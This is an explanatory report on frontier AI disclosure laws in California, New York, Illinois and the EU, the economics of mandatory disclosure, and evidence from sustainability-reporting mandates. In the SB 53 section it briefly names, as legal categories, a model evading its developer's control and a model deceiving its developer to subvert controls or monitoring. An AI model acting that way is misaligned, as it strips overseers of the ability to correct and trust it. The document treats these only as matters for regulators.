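# Mandatory transparency rules for frontier AI developers and their effects on reporting

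## What must frontier AI developers disclose by law?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. For several years, most of these companies chose to publish documents about how they test for such dangers. Since January 1, 2026, a California law has required the largest of them to do so, and the European Union, New York and Illinois have adopted similar requirements.

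This kind of rule is called mandatory disclosure. It creates a legal duty to publish information or give it to an authority, but not to reach any level of performance. For example, an emissions-reporting law requires a factory to publish how much it emits but does not require it to emit less. Scholars of accounting, economics and law have studied for decades whether such duties change what companies report, but for AI developers the question arose barely a year ago.

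Most of the AI rules concern two documents, the safety framework and the model report. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It usually lists some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, and the safeguards the developer will add once a model has those capabilities. Developers publish a model report with a new model to describe its uses, its limits and the results of its risk tests. They call this report a system card or model card, and it can run from a page or two to a few hundred.

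Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In the opening findings of their law, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made publication an industry practice, but wrote that not all of them were providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient". The case for the law was that voluntary publication was patchy and that a company could stop at any time.

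### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The details below follow the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A laboratory with almost no sales therefore counts as large if a parent company with enough revenue controls it.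 Nearly all the demanding duties fall on large frontier developers.

The risk at issue is narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
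- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm that accumulates one person at a time, no matter how large the total, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm in many separate conversations. It also excludes the lawful activities of the federal government.

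A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside evaluators, and the review before a model is released or used extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover internal governance, the response to critical safety incidents, the use of national and international standards, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Finally, it must explain when the developer will revise it and address the risk from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's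 oversight.

SB 53 lists many subjects that a framework must cover but sets no standards for them. The developer decides where a threshold lies and which safeguards are enough. But the law also requires developers to "comply with" their published frameworks, so a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. This goes beyond disclosure, since the state enforces standards that the company wrote for itself. Companies therefore have a reason to word their frameworks cautiously, because a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate" is hard to violate.

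The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may make material changes, including ones that weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model: the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in an ordinary system card. The statute requires only summaries of these items and doesn't prescribe any tests, format or minimum level of detail.

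A developer must publish a model report when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to others for use. It does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, perhaps to help build the next model. But a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

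Incident reports go to the same office and are equally confidential. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority such as the police. The statute counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
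- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable under this definition if nobody is hurt, which is a strange result for a law about early warning. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

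Developers may black out parts of the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles "comply or explain", a type of rule common in corporate governance that lets a firm omit a disclosure if it says why. California's rule is stricter as written because it allows only certain reasons. In practice, the developer judges whether its reason qualifies, and no official has the job of routinely comparing the redacted text with the original.

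Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The law also protects some whistleblowers. It defines a "covered employee" as one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not prevent covered employees from telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists, and engineers outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower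 law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company bears the heavy burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

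The penalties are mild. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act but do not face this penalty. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), developers' duties have applied since January 1, 2026, and the requirements that start in 2027 are mainly the state's own annual reports.

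### Where the other laws differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's SB 53 but now closely resembles it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

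New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and bills the large developers for its costs. The office can write rules that add reporting duties without a new vote of the legislature. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the clock starts once it has enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This earlier starting point may matter more than the shorter deadline, since a company can delay a clock that starts at discovery by putting off confirming what it already suspects. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

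The act requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners in a statement filed with the office every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 percent. These filings will give the state a record of concentrated ownership, meaning control of a firm by one or a few owners, such as a founder, a family, a parent company or a government. In other industries, concentrated ownership often affects how a firm responds to disclosure rules. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the act does not specify whether the list will include their owners' names.

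Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template, and much of the Illinois text matches California's. The Illinois act has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's and also requires ownership filings, though it requires them annually. Its whistleblower section is similar to California's. According to the National Law Review, the penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

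Illinois adds a requirement for assurance, an outside party's check that a report is accurate or complete. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify this as the significant step beyond the other two states. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, if necessary on the company's premises and without taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the internal controls. The developer then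 has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries, so it excludes incident reporting, which is in a different section. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. State officials who ask for the audit report receive it with redactions too. The act takes effect in January 2027 and sets no later date for model reports, but these must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This mismatch should do little harm, because SB 53 already requires the same companies to have a framework.

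Unlike the state laws, the European Union's AI Act regulates AI across the whole economy, and one chapter covers general-purpose models. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. By requiring mitigation, the Act regulates providers' conduct as well as their disclosures, which the state laws do only through the "comply with" clause.

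In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that gives more detail on the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance with the Act, while providers that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means. As in California, signatories write a safety framework and a model report, but they send the full versions to the AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so it may see little of what the regulator holds. American readers can see only the documents written for publication. The Code's incident rules are also wider than California's. They call for a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights even if no one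 is hurt.

The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, which is 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the power to fine took effect a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

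| Law | Public | Only to an authority | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; model report with summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries on risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue; no routine check of published documents | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
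| New York, RAISE Act | As California, with the framework "in detail"; list of large developers | As California; ownership statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As California; summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | As California; ownership statement | Independent auditor; state emergency management agency; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
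| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of framework and model report, where necessary to address risk | Full framework and model report; serious incident reports | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. The dispute over whether the federal government would pre-empt state AI laws has been going on since before Newsom signed SB 53. In the summer of 2025, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws reached the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

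The White House then tried other routes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 his administration proposed a national framework, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws were already pre-empted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the three is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws this way. At the end of November no court had ruled on the administration's theories.

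A bill in Congress threatens the state laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, and under it federal law would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside review. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

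That version may have been dropped. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make federal law a minimum standard and keep stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. They also note that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are on course to take effect in January.

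### What it would mean for the laws to work

People who argue about whether disclosure laws "work" often mean different things. A law can achieve any one of at least four outcomes without achieving the others.

When a developer releases a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the simplest outcome is that it publishes a report. Anyone with a web browser can check for the report on release day, so publishing one is the easiest duty to enforce and the easiest for researchers to count.

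Reports can also differ in content. One might include the test the developer ran, the model's score, the score that would have caused concern and the outside experts who took part. Another might include only a statement that the company conducted rigorous evaluations in line with industry best practice. That statement is boilerplate, generic wording that meets a reporting duty but gives little information about the particular firm. Judging content requires some expertise and a scoring scheme, and two careful readers may score the same report differently.

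A detailed report can still be wrong. The developer may have tested an early version of the model, given it too little time on each problem, or left out the one test it failed. Accuracy is much harder for outsiders to check than detail, because the evidence is in the company's own files. To keep reports accurate, California relies on whistleblowers and a ban on false statements, Illinois will add auditors, and the EU has a regulator that can ask for the files.

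Finally, the developer may act differently because it knows it will have to publish the result. It might delay the release, add a safeguard or run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Most supporters of these laws see this as their main purpose, but it is the hardest outcome to show because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the law.

For all four outcomes, no one can observe what would have happened without the law. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms under a new rule with the change in similar firms not under it.

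Suppose a state requires its mining companies to report on safety, and a researcher scores every company's annual report from 0 to 100 for specific safety information. Before the law the companies in that state average 40 points. Afterwards they average 65. It is tempting to credit the law with all 25 points, but reports may have been getting fuller anyway, because investors were asking questions or a disaster had been in the news. So the researcher looks at similar mines in a neighbouring state with no such law, and finds that their average went from 38 to 50. Those 12 points came without any legal duty. The estimate of the law's effect is the difference between the two changes:

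(65 − 40) − (50 − 38) = 25 − 12 = 13 points

The method assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can't prove it, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the law, and distrust the estimate if the groups did not.

Two common problems, anticipation and spillover, make a law look weaker than it is. Anticipation occurs if the mining companies start to prepare while the bill is still under debate. They might then already average 46 in the "before" year, and the estimated effect would be (65 − 46) − 12 = 7. Spillover occurs if mines in the neighbouring state copy the new style of report, perhaps because the same parent company owns them. Their average might then reach 56, and the estimate would be 25 − (56 − 38) = 7. In both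 cases the law's true effect is 13.

This method is poorly suited to AI. SB 53 applied to all of the few large frontier developers on the same day, and the firms outside the law are a poor comparison group because they are smaller or further from the frontier. Most of the covered companies were also publishing frameworks and system cards long before 2026, some of them when legislation was clearly coming. Comparing their 2025 and 2026 reports gives the equivalent of the 25-point figure, but not the 12-point one.

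## Why would a legal duty change what a firm reports?

Economists have an old argument that a disclosure law should change almost nothing. If buyers assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet, any seller with something better to report will report it, so the law only compels what firms would do anyway. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers can work out that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty, so the seller does best to write the true number.

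Suppose each company in an industry has a safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only companies above 80 publish theirs. Readers who know this will assume that each silent company scores 40, the average for the silent group. Companies between 40 and 80 would then do better to publish. Once they do, the silent average falls to 20, and companies between 20 and 40 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of zero has no reason to publish.

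Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold them but not misstate them. Grossman proved it for a monopolist, so the argument doesn't depend on competition, and the small number of frontier AI developers is not in itself an objection. Buyers only need to think through the seller's motives, and don't need past experience with the seller.

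Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require disclosure, and asked what a disclosure requirement adds when lying is already illegal. California's SB 53 includes both kinds of rule. If Grossman's conditions held for frontier AI, the state could have banned false statements about catastrophic risk without also requiring disclosure.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

Grossman assumed that disclosure costs nothing, an assumption Robert Verrecchia dropped in 1983. In Verrecchia's model, as Zhu describes it in *Verrecchia (1983)*, publishing lowers the firm's value by a fixed amount, so the firm withholds any news below a threshold. Preparing the report is part of the cost, but the larger part is usually that competitors can read it. A detailed account of a safety test might help a rival developer improve its own model, or help an attacker decide which safeguard to try first.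 When publishing is costly, a silent firm may have terrible results or mediocre ones that aren't worth the cost of publishing. Readers can't tell which, so they judge silent firms by their average, and the mediocre firms make the terrible ones look better.

Silence is also ambiguous when readers don't know whether the firm has the information. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain Ronald Dye's 1985 model of this case. Some managers have no news and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can also stay silent, and because readers can't tell the two groups apart, they judge the firms with bad news too favorably. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses, whose listeners have to judge both the facts and how much the witness knows.

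Smith suggests that when managers plainly have information but don't disclose it, costs are the more likely explanation. He cites research showing that firms often redact the contracts they must file with American securities regulators. Both explanations apply to AI developers. Everyone knows that a large developer has tested its flagship model in some way, but few outsiders know whether it has tested for a particular danger or what it has found in models that only its staff use.

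Grossman's argument also requires claims that people can check, as anyone can check the number of apples in a box by opening it and counting. He contrasted this with a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to say and too vague to verify. The doctor could describe his contributions to the field in detail, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand them. A developer's claim that its safeguards are robust is much like the doctor's. Milgrom's version requires even more, because his buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do.

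*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in laws that require AI developers to disclose facts about their training data. Outsiders can't learn by questioning a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer paid its data workers what it claimed. Safety claims are somewhat easier to check, since independent researchers can attack a released model themselves. But they can't repeat the developer's tests on a version it never released.

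Grossman proposed warranties for products whose quality is hard to describe. A carmaker may be unable to prove that it builds good cars, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers can distrust a carmaker that won't. Warranties don't work for catastrophic risk, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns and most of the victims would not be its customers.

Readers also have limited time and expertise. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst of those he was given, so he isn't fooled, but he doesn't learn how bad they are. Real readers may be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on social and environmental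 reporting, points out that such reports reach consumers and others with little experience of reading company disclosures. Someone who doesn't know that a test for bioweapon risk exists won't notice that a report omits it.

Unravelling pushes firms to disclose because buyers pay less when they suspect the worst. Even perfectly sceptical buyers don't create that pressure if they don't care about the information. A company that buys an AI model to write software may pay the same even if it suspects the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Christensen and colleagues argue that an economic case for compulsory disclosure needs something of this kind, such as information that is worth more to the public than to the firm, since firms would already publish anything that was profitable to publish.

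### A worked example

The safety scores above can show how much a penalty changes this. Each firm knows its own score and can either publish it exactly or stay silent. Readers credit a firm that publishes with its true score, and a silent firm with the average score of all silent firms. A firm that publishes gives up 20 points, in the same units as the readers' credit.

Call the cut-off score T, and suppose every firm below it stays silent. Since the scores are evenly spread, the silent firms average T/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so with c as the cost of publishing:

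T − c = T/2

T = 2c = 2 × 20 = 40

Firms that score below 40 therefore stay silent, and readers credit each of them with 20 points. Publishing uses up 20 points, so a firm that scores 30 would keep only 10 by publishing and prefers silence, while a firm that scores 50 would keep 30 and publishes.

Now suppose a law requires publication, and a silent firm faces an expected penalty p of 5 points. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so it could be a fine of 50 points with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The equation becomes:

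T − c = T/2 − p

T = 2(c − p) = 2 × (20 − 5) = 30

The share of firms that stay silent falls by a quarter, from 40 percent to 30 percent. The cut-off moves by 10 points, twice the penalty, because of unravelling. At first the penalty leads only firms scoring between 35 and 40 to publish. This lowers the average score of the silent firms from 20 to 17.5, which leads firms scoring as low as 32.5 to publish, and so on towards a cut-off of 30. But the firms that stay silent have the lowest scores, and they are the ones the public most needs to know about. All firms publish only when the expected penalty reaches 20 points, the full cost of publishing. If the cost exceeds the expected penalty by 50 points or more, no firm gains by publishing.

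These numbers assume that scores are evenly spread, although silence ends at p = c for any spread. The example also assumes that all firms face the same cost and penalty, that readers know both, and that firms care only about the cost, the penalty and readers' opinions. A real developer with bad results probably has more to lose from publishing than one with good results, so making it publish would take a larger penalty.

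Dye's problem can produce just as much silence even when publishing costs nothing. If one firm in five has not tested and cannot prove it, the untested firms average 50 points and raise the score that readers assume for a silent firm. Tested firms that scored below about 31 then stay silent. A legal duty can help even if the fine is small. When the law requires every firm to test and publish, readers know that a silent firm either has bad results or disregards the law, so they can go back to assuming the worst. SB 53 only partly does this, because each developer decides which tests to promise in its framework.

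### Fines set against revenue

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the Attorney General caught every offender and always won the maximum, a developer would still save money by withholding bad results if reporting them would cost it more than $1 million. A developer at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 17 and a half hours. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes it in every 26 minutes, and could lose far more if a frank report deterred a single large customer or delayed a release by a day.

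The European Union can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, about eleven days of revenue, or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. Even if that developer thought it had only a 1 in 600 chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty would be $1 million, which is the most California can impose. Actual fines in either place could be much lower.

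This comparison leaves out costs that could exceed a single fine. California's cap applies to each violation, so ten missing documents might mean $10 million, depending on how a court counts violations. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could also cost more than a fine if it delayed a product. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, which would cost a successful company much more than eleven days of that model's sales.

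Reputation is harder to value in dollars. According to Smith, managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. He suggests that some want a reputation for candor and others fear being sued for staying silent. If investors and officials catch a developer hiding a test result, they may discount its good results too. Customers such as banks and government agencies can also refuse to buy a model without a system card, and a single contract may be worth many times $1 million. A law makes it easier for customers to demand a system card by establishing what it should contain and when it should be ready.

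SB 53 could therefore still have an effect, although its small fine alone is unlikely to persuade a large developer to publish something that would really hurt it. The law also does little to stop a developer from filling every required heading with boilerplate, and the expected penalty for doing so may be close to zero. The worked example doesn't cover this possibility because its firms either publish an exact score or stay silent.

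### How a duty can backfire

A duty to publish can also make reports worse, for example by encouraging developers to make vaguer promises. Suppose a developer has voluntarily promised that outside experts will spend 40 hours attacking each new model before release. If it runs out of time and allows only 25, it suffers some embarrassment, and under SB 53 it has also broken the law, which requires it to comply with its own published framework. It can avoid this by promising "appropriate external testing", which 25 hours would satisfy, and perhaps even 5. Christensen and colleagues note a similar hazard in financial reporting, where overly optimistic statements about the future can expose a firm to lawsuits.

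In Grossman's model, vague wording wouldn't help the developer, because readers would take "appropriate" to mean the least it could mean. It helps only if readers are less suspicious or don't know what a good promise looks like. If a $1 million fine is too small to make a developer publish bad news, it also gives the developer little reason to water down a promise, although a company's lawyers may advise caution whatever the amount.

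The other risk is that developers will test less. A developer has to report only on the assessments it makes, so it can shorten its report by making fewer of them. In the worked example, readers expect a score of 50 from a firm that they know has not tested. A firm that tests and must publish whatever it finds loses 20 points by publishing, so it averages 50 − 20 = 30. Without the duty, it would publish only scores above 40, which it has a 60 percent chance of getting, so it would lose an average of 12 points by testing. The duty raises that average loss to 20 points. The general reason, according to Smith's slides, is that publication cannot raise readers' estimates on average, because it lowers them for some firms as much as it raises them for others. A firm would therefore rather commit in advance never to publish, and not testing is one way to do that.

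Developers have other reasons to test. They need to find faults before their customers do, and readers may assume that an untested model is dangerous rather than average. SB 53 also requires a developer to run any test it promises in its framework. But a developer that has promised only "appropriate evaluations" can run very few and so have little to summarise.

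## Do firms report more, and better, once reporting is compulsory?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from sustainability reports, in which companies describe their pollution, treatment of workers, safeguards against bribery and similar matters. Researchers also call them corporate social responsibility (CSR) or environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, with much the same meaning. Their history resembles that of AI safety frameworks. Large companies published them voluntarily for years, with uneven results, before governments made them compulsory, and many of the laws let the company decide what a good report contains.

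### How much companies publish

In *The Consequences of Mandatory Corporate Sustainability Reporting*, Ioannou and Serafeim (2019) studied companies in China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa, which had all made this reporting compulsory. They needed a comparison group because reporting was growing quickly even without a legal duty. In 2000, according to an earlier draft of the paper, only 44 firms followed the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes the most widely used standards for sustainability reports. By 2010, 1,973 organisations were publishing such reports, mostly by choice.

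They built the comparison group using propensity score matching. In this method, the researcher estimates how likely each company was to fall under the new rule, given characteristics such as its size and industry, then pairs each company under the rule with one outside it that had about the same likelihood. A large bank should be paired with a similar company, not with a small software firm. They then applied difference-in-differences, using the matched companies as the comparison group.

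Companies under the new rules increased their disclosure more than the companies they were matched with. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but not necessarily large. Matching can't account for causes that researchers don't observe. If a scandal led a government to pass its law and also frightened local companies into publishing more, the estimate of the law's effect would include the scandal's effect too.

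Companies under the rules also became more likely to hire an outside party to check their reports and to adopt common reporting guidelines, although the rules required neither. Ioannou and Serafeim conclude that firms want their reports to be credible and comparable even when this isn't required. One possible reason, from the theory of voluntary disclosure, is that once every company has to publish a report, a company with good results needs another way to stand out, and it can pay for a check that a company with bad results might fail.

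The main result concerns how much firms disclose. Wider use of assurance and guidelines suggests better content and perhaps better accuracy, but this evidence is indirect because a company can follow a guideline and still say little.

Anyone who looks up this study may find a different one under the same title. The draft that Ioannou and Serafeim posted in 2011 compared 58 countries and relied mostly on survey answers about how managers behave, such as whether business leaders seemed socially responsible. An October 2012 revision added company data on energy, waste, water and training. The four-country study had replaced all this by 2015, the date given by PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. The version posted in May 2017 has the same abstract as the chapter published in 2019. The early draft was about conduct and had no findings on reporting, so the later work doesn't overturn any, and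 the draft is the wrong version to cite as evidence that laws produce fuller reports.

*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) covers 37,129 listed companies in 52 countries between 2000 and 2017. By 2017, 29 of those countries required some form of ESG reporting. For each company and year, the researchers checked whether either of two large databases held a sustainability report. The share of companies with a report rose by 2.9 percentage points after reporting became compulsory. That rise is about a third of the average share across the whole sample, which was 8.6 percent.

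This is a small number for a legal duty, which one might expect to push the share towards 100 percent. It is small partly because many companies can meet the duty with a few pages in their annual report, and the databases don't count those pages. Some of the duties were also weak. Krueger and colleagues treated comply-or-explain rules as compulsory, as Ioannou and Serafeim had done, although a company can satisfy such a rule with one sentence of explanation. Both studies therefore estimate the average effect of strict and lenient duties, and a strict duty alone would probably have a larger one.

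The increase was largest in the 15 countries that made environmental, social and governance reporting compulsory all at once. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because investors need all three kinds of information to judge a company. The difference may also be due to how they dated the laws. Where a country introduced the three requirements over several years, they counted reporting as compulsory only once all three were in force. Any reports made under the earlier rules were therefore counted as coming before the law, which made its effect look smaller.

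The draft paper measures quality by whether a report followed any version of the GRI's guidelines. On average, this did not improve. But companies with poor ESG ratings became much more likely to file a report, and their reports became more likely to follow the guidelines. Theory would predict the largest effect among these companies, since those with good results had less reason to wait for a law. The abstract reports an increase in quality without making clear that the average company showed none. The measure is also crude, because it is a yes-or-no answer drawn partly from an index in which companies state their own compliance.

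In the version they published in 2024, Krueger and colleagues examine a different outcome, stock liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a company's shares without moving the price. Liquidity tends to improve when investors have more equal information, but it doesn't directly measure what the reports contain. They found that liquidity improved more under government mandates than under other mandates, and more under full compliance rules than under comply-or-explain ones.

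### Companies that reported only when compelled

The European Union's Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which the European Parliament passed in April 2014, makes it possible to separate companies that report willingly from reluctant ones. Starting with financial years that began in 2017, it required large public-interest companies with more than 500 employees to report every year on the environment, their workforce, human rights, corruption and board diversity. Companies could choose any national or international reporting standard, and enforcement was left to the member states.

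Researchers collected the reports of 497 large European companies covered by the directive, for financial years 2012 to 2020. They counted a company as a reporter only if it published a sustainability report, either on its own or combined with its financial report, that followed an international standard.

| When the company published such reports | Companies |
|---|---|
| Throughout the period | 150 |
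| Began before the directive took effect | 54 |
| Began only afterwards | 51 |
| In some years but not others | 69 |
| Never | 173 |

The 150 companies that reported throughout and the 54 early starters make up 41 percent of the total, so many of Europe's largest companies were already reporting when the duty took effect. The 173 that never published such a report may still have complied with the law, because they could put the information in their annual reports. When the researchers also counted annual reports that merely referred to a recognised standard, only 29 companies had never reported.

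They then compared 40 early starters with 37 late starters for which they had enough data. To detect boilerplate they used three readability formulas, including the Gunning fog index:

fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

When the late starters began to publish sustainability reports, their reporting became harder to read, while the readability of the early starters' reporting did not change. The researchers interpret this as a sign that companies forced to report wrote more boilerplate.

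Readability is a poor measure of boilerplate, however. "We care about our people and our planet" has eight words, none of them long, and scores 3.2. "Sulphur dioxide emissions broke the legal limit on nine days" has ten words, two of them with three syllables, and scores 12. The formula rates the second sentence as harder to read, but it is far more informative. Companies often use dense prose to hide bad news, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but a company could also raise its score by replacing slogans with measurements.

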